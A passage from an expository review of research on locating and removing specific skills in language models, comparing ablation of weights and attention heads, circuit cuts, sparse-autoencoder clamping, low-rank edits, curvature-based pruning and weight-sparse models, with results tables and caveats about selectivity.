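where ‖*X*‖ is the length of the list as a vector. They added up the scores over 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and over 500 examples from either MMLU or the reading test RACE. In each layer they took the top few percent of weights for mathematics, struck out any that were also in the top few percent for the other dataset, and set the rest to zero.

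Zeroing the remaining weights eliminated nearly all ability on word problems in five models with one to eight billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and RACE fell about as much as when the researchers zeroed an equal number of random weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, the deleted weights made up 1.51 percent of all parameters with MMLU as the retain set and 1.84 percent with RACE. Sparing the shared weights was necessary, because zeroing the whole mathematics list destroyed the other skills too. The deleted weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers. Repeating the selection with a fresh sample of 100 or more examples identified about 95 percent of the same weights.

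Two further results support a connection between these weights and mathematics. Zeroing them also ruined performance on other mathematics tests, and multiplying them by 1.1 (1.01 in the largest model) raised accuracy on word problems by 3 to 6 points.

But the score doesn't measure what a weight contributes to the answer. |*W*| is the same for both datasets, so a weight's mathematics score differs from its general score only because its input is more or less active on mathematical text. If a neuron responds to digits, the weights that take its output as input would therefore be classed as mathematical whether or not they contribute to reasoning. Christ and colleagues also tried eight cut-offs, from 0.01 to 15 percent, and reported the best one for each model, which probably makes the separation look somewhat better than it is.

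### A few attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, returned to real ablations and found a way to need fewer of them. An obvious search tests all the heads one by one, removes the most damaging, and starts again. Finding five heads in Llama 3.1 8B this way takes 5,120 runs. Bair and colleagues instead switched off random groups of heads. To find heads for mathematics in this model, they used 100 groups of about 20 heads, arranged so that each head was off about equally often, which works out at twice per head. They then fitted a simple additive model:

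accuracy in a run = baseline + sum of *x* over the heads that were off + error

Each head has its own *x*, which is very negative if turning the head off greatly lowers accuracy. A hundred runs are too few to determine 1,024 unknowns, so the fit uses the lasso, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the |*x*|. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points when heads A and B are off, and again by 30 when A and C are off. Either A accounts for 30 points, or B and C account for 30 each. The sum of the |*x*| is 30 in the first case and 60 in the second, so the lasso attributes the drops to A. Recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from few measurements is called compressed sensing.

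The method works only if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. It treats interactions between heads as noise and will usually miss heads that back each other up, because it rarely switches off both in the same run. When each run switches off 2 percent of the heads, a particular pair is off together in about one run in 2,500.

Bair and colleagues applied the method to six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for the heads used for math word problems (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP), swearing and rhyming, and ablated the top five heads for each skill. The table gives the results for two of the models. "General" is the change in the average score on four tests: MMLU, science questions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description.

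| Skill | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | General | Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 78.5 and 37.8 | −1.0 | 82.6 and 22.1 | −1.0 |
| Python programs | 58.4 and 46.7 | −0.7 | 37.6 and 2.7 | −3.7 |
| Swearing | 100 and 20.0 | −0.5 | 100 and 38.8 | −0.3 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 and 47.2 | −2.7 | 38.9 and 11.2 | −3.6 |

Removing five random heads from the Llama model lowered its scores by 6 points on word problems and about 1 point on programs, so the chosen heads clearly matter more than most. The evidence is much stronger for mathematics than for coding in the Llama models, which kept most of their programming ability. The search was also noisy. Bair and colleagues ran four versions of the programming search on Llama 3.1 8B, and only one head appeared in all four lists of five.

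The average across the general tests hides uneven damage. Removing the coding heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its HellaSwag score from 80.4 to 71.3 but barely changed its MMLU score. Quirke's stricter measure, which subtracts the worst damage to any other skill, gives a selectivity of about 26 points, compared with 31 when using the average. Part of the selectivity also comes from filtering. The search sometimes returned heads whose removal damages many skills, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads and left out of their lists. Removing one such head, in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, lowers scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on coding and 38 on the general tests.

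A skill needs its heads, but they are far from enough on their own. When Bair and colleagues kept a task's own heads and removed most of the others, the models did poorly even on that task.

Whole heads were the least selective components to cut in the 2024 experiments on coding, yet cutting them works well here. One difference is that Pochinkov and Schoots chose heads by how active they were, not by the effect of removing them. The tests also differ, because errors compound over the steps of a word problem or a program, as they do in exploit development, while next-token accuracy is measured on each token separately.

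### Coding regions before and after compression

Developers rarely deploy a model with exactly the weights that training produced. They may store the weights with fewer bits (quantization), set many of them to zero to save computation (pruning), or adapt the model to a new use. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (Kum, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the weights that support coding in the original model still support it after these changes.

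They first had to find those weights. For every weight they calculated the gradient estimate on code in ten programming languages and on Wikipedia articles in six human languages:

score = sum over languages of |*w* × (sum over examples of ∂*L*/∂*w*)|

Slopes can therefore cancel within a language but not between languages. The coding region consists of the weights in the top *k* percent for code that are not in the top *k* percent for Wikipedia. Kum and colleagues compared each region with a control set of the same size, spread over the same weight matrices and with the same mixture of large and small weights. This control is better than a random set because deleting large weights tends to do more harm, regardless of their function.

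The results for *k* = 0.5 are below. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python tasks, and the code used to define the region contained no Python.

| Model | Condition | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | intact | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| | region off | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 |
| | control off | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B | intact | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 |
| | region off | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 |
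| | control off | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | intact | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| | region off | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 |
| | control off | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 |

The region is necessary for coding but not specific to it, at least in the largest model, where ablating it lowered scores by 62.8 points on HumanEval and 63.5 on word problems. Quirke's measure of selectivity would be slightly negative there, although the HumanEval score could not have fallen any further. Coding and word problems are much better separated in the 3-billion-parameter model. Kum and colleagues describe the regions as biased toward code but not exclusive to it.

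Next, they tested each region in altered versions of its model. They altered each of three models in seven ways, using three methods of quantizing to four bits, three methods of pruning 30 percent of the weights, and LoRA. The weights keep their positions under all seven, so the researchers could switch off the original region in each altered model without searching again. HumanEval scores fell to zero or nearly zero in all 21 altered models. When the control sets were switched off instead, the models kept at least 61 percent of their coding scores.

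When Kum and colleagues repeated the search on the altered models, though, they found rather different regions. Each new region contained between 22 and 73 percent of the weights in the old one, with a median of about 60 percent. Sampling noise can't explain this, because repeating the search on the same model with different examples gave an overlap of at least 92.7 percent.

The weights common to both regions, those only in the old region, and those only in the new region were ablated separately. Ablating the common weights did the most damage in 20 of the 21 pairs, sometimes even when they were the smallest group. But it brought coding to zero in only four pairs. In most of the others, ablating the old region brought coding to zero only because it also removed weights outside the common group.

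Removing either of two sets of weights can destroy a skill even if the sets share only half their entries. Each set needs to contain enough of the important weights, but it doesn't need to contain all the weights that serve the skill, and it can include others that don't. This is convenient for developers, since a region found once may also work on compressed copies of the model. However, a successful ablation doesn't identify a unique location for coding, because several different sets of weights would pass the same test.

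In the LoRA comparison, the original model was fully fine-tuned, and both versions had trained on the same 500 general instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when someone adapts a model specifically to restore its coding ability.

### Heads whose removal helps

A component can also impair a skill. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) ablated every attention head of three small models one at a time, kept the ten whose removal helped most on a given task, and then tried ablating every pair and triple of those ten. Ablating the best combination improved accuracy on fresh examples in all twelve pairings of a model with a task. The 3B-parameter SmolLM3 went from 70.4 to 83.5 percent on arithmetic, and Llama 3.2 3B went from 47.8 to 53.0 percent on short programs. Nine of the twelve gains were below 3 percentage points. Nguyen and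 colleagues acknowledge that screening heads individually will miss any whose removal helps only in combination.

Gains like these make a retain score harder to interpret. An average over several tests can stay the same because an ablation damages one skill but improves another by removing interference.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how training could produce such heads. It applies to a model with one attention layer and three heads that learns two tasks at once. *U*, *V* and *W* are independent random values of 1 or −1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed positive numbers.

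| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| A | *U* and *V* | *bV* |
| B | *U* and *W* | *aU* + *cW* |

The model's output is a weighted sum of *U*, *V* and *W*, and each coefficient is a sum of contributions from the heads. The coefficient of *U* has to be the same for both tasks. The correct value is 0 for task A and *a* for task B, so the best compromise is *a*/2, which leaves a squared error of *a*²/4 on each task.

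According to the theorem, training puts nearly all of each coefficient into one head. The random starting weights determine which head that is, independently for each of the three variables. The head that carries *U* therefore carries neither *V* nor *W* with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In that case, removing it sets the coefficient of *U* to zero, which lowers the error on task A from *a*²/4 to 0 and raises the error on task B from *a*²/4 to *a*².

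The proof rests on strong assumptions. The model receives *U*, *V* and *W* as separate coordinates, so it does not have to learn them. All its weight matrices are diagonal, so no head can combine one variable with another. The starting weights are random and very small, and each training step uses the exact average error over all possible inputs. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism explains their results in language models.

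The ban on combining variables matters most for composite capabilities, because they consist largely of computing one thing from others. The benefit also depends on the tasks conflicting. If both tasks needed *aU*, the same argument would still place *U* in a single head, but removing a head that carried only *U* would raise both errors from 0 to *a*². So even when a feature is in one place, removing it can harm every skill that uses it. Debugging and exploit development are probably closer to this case, since both need an accurate picture of what a program keeps in memory.

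### The skill or one of its steps

Swearing and rhyming are narrower skills than exploit development. Bair and colleagues tested swearing with twelve prompts, most of them requests for swear words to avoid or filter out, and counted the profanities in the answers. Ablating one attention head in Llama 3.1 8B removed about four-fifths of them. The ablation could have changed the model's disposition to swear rather than its knowledge of swear words.

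Word problems and programming are composite, since both require reading a description and planning a solution. However, Bair and colleagues seem to have localized only a small part of mathematics. Two heads accounted for a 35-point drop on word problems in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier research on arithmetic in this model had found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. Disabling the five heads chosen for word problems also cut accuracy on bare arithmetic from 85.3 to 25.1. A model that can't retrieve the numbers will fail a word problem even if it plans the solution well. Retrieving numbers is a poor target for removing a capability, because every other skill that works with numbers presumably needs it too.

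Most of the retain tests are too unlike the removed skills to reveal this kind of damage. HellaSwag and reading comprehension have little in common with programming, and a model could lose much of its ability to reason in steps without losing many points on either. Results look worse when the tasks compared are more closely related. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to separate Python from other code than code from general text, and performance on word problems fell along with coding in every model that Kum and colleagues tested. Bair and colleagues' detailed tables give no programming scores for models without their mathematics heads, or mathematics scores for models without their coding heads. Li and Subramani did compare tasks in this way, and most of their circuits of heads and MLP blocks failed the tests. Of the four groups, only Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove one kind of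 programming, Python, and keep the rest.

A model may also fail because it can no longer produce an answer in the required form. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether their pruned models have forgotten how to program or only how to handle text laid out like code. The sample answers that Christ and colleagues print suggest a similar problem. Asked how much more money a girl needs for a wallet, the pruned Llama 3.2 1B states the price, then repeats that her parents and grandparents gave her $15 until it runs out of space, and never reaches the arithmetic. Word problems call for several sentences of reasoning, whereas MMLU and RACE call for a choice among given options, so damage to the ability to write long answers would look like damage to mathematics. But Christ and colleagues also report losses on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, so the form of the answer can't be the whole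 explanation.

Removing universal heads causes failures that are easier to recognize. Without one of them, Llama 3.1 8B answered every MBPP task with the same function, which tests whether a number is prime. It scored zero, as it would have if it had lost the ability to program, so one has to read the answers to see that something else went wrong.

WMDP is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.2 3B, Bair and colleagues found one attention head whose removal lowered the biology score from 64.5 to 23.4 and the cybersecurity score from 40.7 to 25.6, where guessing would give 25. Scores on word problems, programming and HellaSwag hardly changed. But the score on MMLU, which has the same format and mostly harmless content, fell from 60.4 to 23.7, so the head is evidently needed for a certain kind of multiple-choice question, whatever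 the subject. Without the MMLU result, the model might have seemed to keep its dangerous knowledge in that one head. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues found no such head, and removing the best five heads for cybersecurity lowered that score only from 45.9 to 43.3.

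## Finding a skill in circuits, features and low-rank subspaces

Because skills often share heads and neurons, removing a smaller unit may do less harm to other skills. Suppose one head finds the line where a program defines a variable, and both debugging and exploit development need this result. Ablating the head damages both skills. Blocking only the connection from that head to a component that serves exploit development might spare debugging. Similarly, ablating one feature's direction may spare other features that use the same neurons. A weight matrix can perform several operations at once, and an edit can subtract one and leave the rest.

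Finer units also give a search more candidates to choose from. The language model GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads but 11,611 connections between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output. With that many candidates, a search is more likely to find an edit that makes the model fail a test without removing the skill the test measures.

### Patching activations and cutting connections

Most searches for circuits use activation patching, which compares two nearly identical inputs. "Ruth and Omar sat down to lunch. Ruth passed the salt to" should continue with "Omar". If the second sentence begins with "Omar" instead, the right continuation is "Ruth". The experimenter runs the model on both texts, copies one component's activation from the altered run into the original run, and measures how far the model shifts toward the wrong name:

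patching score of *c* = *m* in the original run − *m* with *c*'s activation from the altered run

Here *m* is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Both texts have the same grammar, topic and format, so a component that handles only those things has nearly the same activation in both runs and scores close to zero. Zeroing each component instead would not filter out such components. But the method needs pairs of inputs that differ only in what the model must use the skill to work out, and usually a one-token answer. Such pairs are easy to write for names and sums, and much harder for a task like exploit development, where the answer is a long series of actions.

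Large studies estimate these scores with gradients. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), one of the two methods that Li and Subramani used, multiplies the difference between the two activations by the average gradient over several points between the altered input and the original. Averaging corrects the estimate in the earlier example, where the weight was 1, the error was (*w* − 1)², and the gradient estimate was 0. The average slope between 0 and 1 is −1, and multiplying it by the change in *w*, also −1, gives 1, the true increase in error from removing the weight.

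The same idea works for connections. Because each component's input is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term of it for one receiving component and leave that term in place for all the others. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, used such cuts to make GPT-2 Small less toxic. They gave every connection an adjustable number *w* between 0 and 1, and the receiving component got

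*w* × actual output + (1 − *w*) × substitute

where the substitute was either zero or the sender's average output. They froze the model and trained only these numbers, rewarding low error on ordinary web text, high error on toxic posts from the forum 4chan, and few cuts. At the end they rounded each number to 0 or 1. With zero as the substitute, the search cut 12 connections. With averages and slightly different settings, it cut 84.

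The table compares the results with ordinary fine-tuning toward the same goal. A classifier scored the toxicity of the model's continuations from 0 to 1. The "worst prompts" are those for which the original model scored above 0.9. The last three columns give the average prediction error.

| Model | Toxicity | Toxicity, worst prompts | Toxic text | Ordinary text | Ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
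| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

The cuts did very little harm but also removed very little. Li and colleagues define removal as a high error on the unwanted text, and the model with 84 cuts predicted toxic text slightly better than the original did. Its own writing became milder, so the cuts seem to have changed the model's disposition without removing the underlying ability. Fine-tuning had a far larger effect, but it impaired the model's ability to continue ordinary text that follows something toxic.

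Cutting worked better in a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits. Li and colleagues removed 400 of its 38,000 connections, which lowered accuracy on the digit 3 from nearly perfect to 21 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99 to 97 percent. Recognizing a 3 is a much simpler skill than writing, and there are fewer alternative ways for a network to do it.

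Alternative routes protect a skill from cuts, just as backup heads protect it from ablation. *CLUE* (2025) extracts one circuit from the forget set and another from the retain set, and classifies the links in each circuit as AND or OR gates. Cutting one input disables an AND gate, but disabling an OR gate requires cutting every input.

### How much circuits overlap

Cutting connections may be necessary because different tasks can use the same heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the other was to name the color of one object, given a list of three objects and their colors. Both circuits detect a repeated item. The names circuit marks it as one to avoid and copies the other name, while the color circuit marks it as the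 one to look for and copies its color. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 percent) were in both. The circuits shared most of the heads that did the final copying but used different heads to mark what to copy or avoid.

The shared heads also behave similarly in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6 percent of the color questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle-layer heads so that the color circuit worked more like the names circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and later heads changed as the names circuit predicted. Deleting the copying heads to remove one task would therefore damage the other. The parts specific to each task are the few heads that do the marking and their connections to the copying heads. Not all circuits overlap this much, however. A known circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads with the names circuit.

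Later studies found overlap between less similar tasks. Li and Subramani measured it by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. In their results, changing the extraction method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits extracted with EAP-IG for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits extracted for the same task with EAP-IG and with their other method overlapped by only 0.23.

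Many of the components shared across tasks are MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six of Li and Subramani's tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* found that every circuit included every MLP block, and that most of the connections common to all tasks ran between MLP blocks. Attention heads are more specialized. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, *K-MSHC* (2025) found that the heads for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20 percent when it counted weaker heads, about 9 percent with a stricter threshold, and very little among the strongest heads.

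In Li and Subramani's more specific neuron circuits, ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons. However, these circuits varied from example to example. Typically, only about 4 percent of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in at least half of the other circuits for the same task. Deleting those recurring neurons still did considerable damage, but it left in place most of the neurons that any one example used.

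Even variants of one task can rely on partly different connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between the circuits for such variants. In one case, a circuit reproduced 93 percent of a model's behavior on the variant it came from, while a circuit from another variant reproduced 39 percent. Heads may carry over better than connections. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73 percent of one class of task heads stayed the same whether the prompt gave instructions or used another style. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to develop exploits would still need a forget set with many kinds of exploit, because removing the components identified from one kind might leave the model able to develop others.

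*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) provides the best evidence for separate circuits. It compared ten tasks in five models with about two to eight billion parameters, defining each circuit as the highest-scoring 2.5 percent of connections. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" used a circuit similar to the one for calculating the same sum written in words. Spelling out the same expression without calculating it used a different circuit. Circuits for arithmetic and grammar overlapped little, and neither could perform the other's tasks.

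Kisako and colleagues tested this by keeping a circuit's connections and patching all the others from an altered input. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for a task, and gives less evidence about what deleting it would do. Suppose grammar uses connections 1 to 10 and arithmetic uses connections 6 to 20. Grammar fails if only the arithmetic circuit is kept, because connections 1 to 5 are missing, but it also fails if the arithmetic circuit is deleted, because that removes connections 6 to 10. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few important shared connections could support several tasks, so low overlap need not mean independence.

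Kisako and colleagues compared the circuit that models use to choose the order of arithmetic operations with the one they use to calculate the result, and neither circuit could fully do the other's task. A person working out "6 + 2 * 5" has to decide which operation comes first, but the models may instead combine several terms at once or rely on rules of thumb, the researchers suggest. If a model also develops exploits by steps unlike those in a textbook, a search for the textbook steps could find circuits that the skill doesn't use.

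### Clamping features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of features. It has many more features than the activation has dimensions, but it uses only a few for each token:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the activation, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* is the feature's strength, which is zero or positive. Training rewards reconstructing *x* accurately and penalizes using many features. The features are not labeled in advance, so researchers infer what each one represents from the text on which it is active.

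Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used these features to suppress hazardous biology in two Gemma models with about two billion parameters. They discarded features that were active on more than about 1 percent of ordinary Wikipedia text, ranked the rest by how often they were active on hazardous biology, and took the top 10, 20 or 50. Whenever a selected feature became active, they replaced its strength *f* with a negative number −*c*, which changes the activation to

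*x* − (*f* + *c*)*d*

Setting *f* to zero, the usual ablation, had almost no effect. One feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation, with a strength of up to 10.9. When Farrell and colleagues set it to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly with more than 99 percent probability. Its confidence began to fall when the feature was set to about −10, and by −20 it gave a particular wrong answer with more than 99 percent probability. One likely reason zeroing had so little effect is that other features carry much of the same information, so the model can answer without this one. Driving the feature far below zero adds a misleading signal rather than removing information.

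A follow-up experiment by Farrell and colleagues raises the same doubt. They kept the biology features as triggers, but when the features fired, they pushed the activation in random directions instead of the features' own. This was much less effective in the newer Gemma model, so the directions mattered there. In the older model it worked just as well. The features in that model may have only detected hazardous questions, in which case any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

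The researchers compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of a model's weights to distort its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. Both methods could lower the biology score by similar amounts. Clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but appeared to raise prediction error on general web text less. The unrelated questions covered American history, geography, computer science and aging, but not ordinary biology, where clamping a feature for natural selection would probably do the most harm.

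Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so it is a form of suppression. Farrell and colleagues say it may still be useful for models that users can access only through a developer's servers. In later work, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a conditional form of clamping, *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) intervenes while the model is in use, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive sparse autoencoders to make unlearning more selective.

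Features don't clearly improve on neurons as units for finding circuits. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried them, feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

### Low-rank edits for 24 tasks

Instead of looking for an existing unit, a researcher can train an edit and constrain it to be small. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, added low-rank corrections to the attention and MLP matrices of Llama 3.2 1B. Each correction had rank 2, so it could respond to only two directions in its input. For every question, training reduced the gap between a right answer *y*⁺ and a wrong answer *y*⁻:

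gap = log *p*(*y*⁺) − log *p*(*y*⁻)

Further penalties kept the corrections small, concentrated them in few weights, and discouraged effects on general text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error, measured the damage to the model's predictions on general text.

When Fu and colleagues restricted every method to ten components, the trained edit was far more selective than disturbing whole components. It lowered accuracy at choosing the right name by 43 percentage points and raised perplexity only from 11.1 to 11.2. Adding noise to the ten components chosen by causal tracing, a form of activation patching, lowered accuracy by 38 points and raised perplexity to 104. However, the comparison favors the trained edit because only that method was optimized to protect general text.

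In a larger experiment without this restriction, Fu and colleagues tried to remove each of 24 skills in turn. The table below shows some of the results. Its last column gives the average score on held-out questions from all 24 tasks.

| Target | Accuracy, before and after | Perplexity after (11.1 before) | Average score after (0.497 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100 and 0 | 11.1 | 0.516 |
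| Moral reasoning | 94.4 and 19.4 | 11.2 | 0.480 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9 and 51.5 | 11.3 | 0.460 |
| Common sense | 94.9 and 56.4 | 12.4 | 0.379 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 and 24.1 | 17.2 | 0.426 |
| Language generation | 100 and 77.8 | 50.6 | 0.415 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5 and 75.0 | 11.0 | 0.519 |
| Mean of all 24 edits | 67.5 and 41.6 | 13.9 | 0.472 |

Accuracy on spatial reasoning rose, but only by one question if the test had 40 questions, as the percentages suggest. Edits to skills that other tasks need had the largest side effects. Losing one task completely could lower the average over 24 tasks by at most 0.042, so the fall of 0.118 after the common-sense edit must include damage to other skills. Removing exploit development should have smaller side effects because few skills depend on it, although it depends on many.

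The drop in mathematics accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model lost the skill. Fu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of questions on which the model ranks the right answer above a particular wrong one. A model that couldn't distinguish the two should score around 50 percent. A score of zero means that it ranked the wrong answer higher every time, which it could do most reliably if it could still distinguish them. Training encourages this because the loss keeps falling after the model starts to rank the wrong answer higher. On some name questions, the edited model did come to rank the wrong name higher.

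A successful rank-2 edit doesn't establish that a skill occupies two dimensions, because a small change can disable a large mechanism. Fu and colleagues caution that their subspaces need not be unique or minimal. They did not run a relearning test, and subtracting the correction would restore the skills at once.

### Sorting weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separates weights by how widely a model uses them. Curvature measures how sharply the error rises when the weights move in a given direction. A passage the model memorized word for word may depend strongly on a direction that hardly any other text uses, so that direction should look flat when its curvature is averaged over a large collection of texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 on one text in 10,000 and none elsewhere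 averages 0.01, whereas a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text averages 1.

To estimate the average, the researchers passed about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded each weight matrix's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. From the inputs they computed perpendicular directions *v*, each with a number *μ* for how strongly inputs vary along it. From the gradients they computed directions *u*, each with a number *λ* for how sensitive the error is to it. Any weight matrix *W* can then be written as

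*W* = sum over all pairs of *C* × *u vᵀ*, with estimated curvature *λμ* for each pair

where *C* is the amount of that pair in the matrix. They kept the pairs with the highest curvature, until these made up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest from some MLP matrices in three layers of OLMo 2 7B.

The original model recited 99.9 percent of a set of memorized training passages exactly, and the edited model recited 3.4 percent. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The method sorts the weights without examples of memorized text, although the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit.

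The edit's effect on other skills fell between its effects on recitation and reasoning. The edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without a source and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. Scores fell most on rare kinds of fact, with a 78 percent relative drop on naming the heads of companies.

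Within mathematics, the edit mainly damaged arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Like ablating Bair and colleagues' attention heads, this edit could make a composite skill fail by breaking one of its simplest parts. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized its sums or calculated them with narrow procedures.

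Curvature distinguishes weights by how broadly they are used, whatever the subject, so it can't isolate exploit development by itself. Techniques for defeating a particular defense are probably rare in training data and may rely on flat (low-curvature) directions. Deleting all the flat directions would also remove arithmetic and uncommon facts, but it would leave the broad reasoning that exploitation needs.

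### Decomposing all the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to divide a network into its actual mechanisms, whatever their shape. It trains a set of parts to sum to the original weights. Each part should be simple, and as few as possible should matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the parts that don't matter for an input must also leave the output unchanged. This last condition resembles the selectivity that a developer wants. If some parts matter only for writing exploits, deleting them should leave debugging unchanged.

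The first version of the method stored every part as a complete copy of the network's weights, which took too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, each the product of one input direction and one output direction. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can handle features in superposition. The stochastic version tests the last condition by removing random combinations of unneeded pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also search for the combinations whose removal does the most damage and train the pieces to withstand it. This matters for unlearning because deleting a skill means removing one particular combination, which random tests may have missed.

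Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into pieces, many of which had roles that people could interpret. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which helps explain why ablating single heads gives mixed results. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited pieces by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions.

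Fully decomposing a model takes a great deal of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the pieces that process chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. They extracted a smaller model from a four-layer one that handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7 percent of the computation of the published full decomposition. They also deleted memorized sequences from a twelve-layer model with negligible effects on other inputs. However, a memorized sequence is closer to a single fact than to a skill, and keeping only CSS is easier than removing it while preserving the rest of programming. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is also less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

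### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided searching for hidden units by training models whose ordinary parts are easier to separate. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stays nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

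The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Ablating a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

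The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. But the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, and the other 32 presumably serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues also found that some of the circuit's parts respond to unrelated things in the training data. Even in a circuit this small, cutting connections may therefore be safer than deleting whole parts.

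Individual weights are also easier to interpret in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights each had a recognizable function, which was not the case in ordinary dense models.

At a fixed total size, making a model's weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They have also begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with layers that translate between the two, but those results are preliminary. Sparse models this small can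 learn to close a string but not to develop an exploit, so researchers can't yet use them to test whether exploit development has a small circuit of its own.

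## Whether locating a skill helps to remove it

Developers search a network for a skill in the hope of learning where to intervene. They usually reason that part P carries the skill, so changing P is the best way to remove it. That conclusion needs several further assumptions:

- The search found the weights that store or compute the skill, and not a place that its results merely pass through.
- The rest of the network will not make up for the change to P.
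- Changing some other part would not work just as well.
- The skills to be kept make little use of P.

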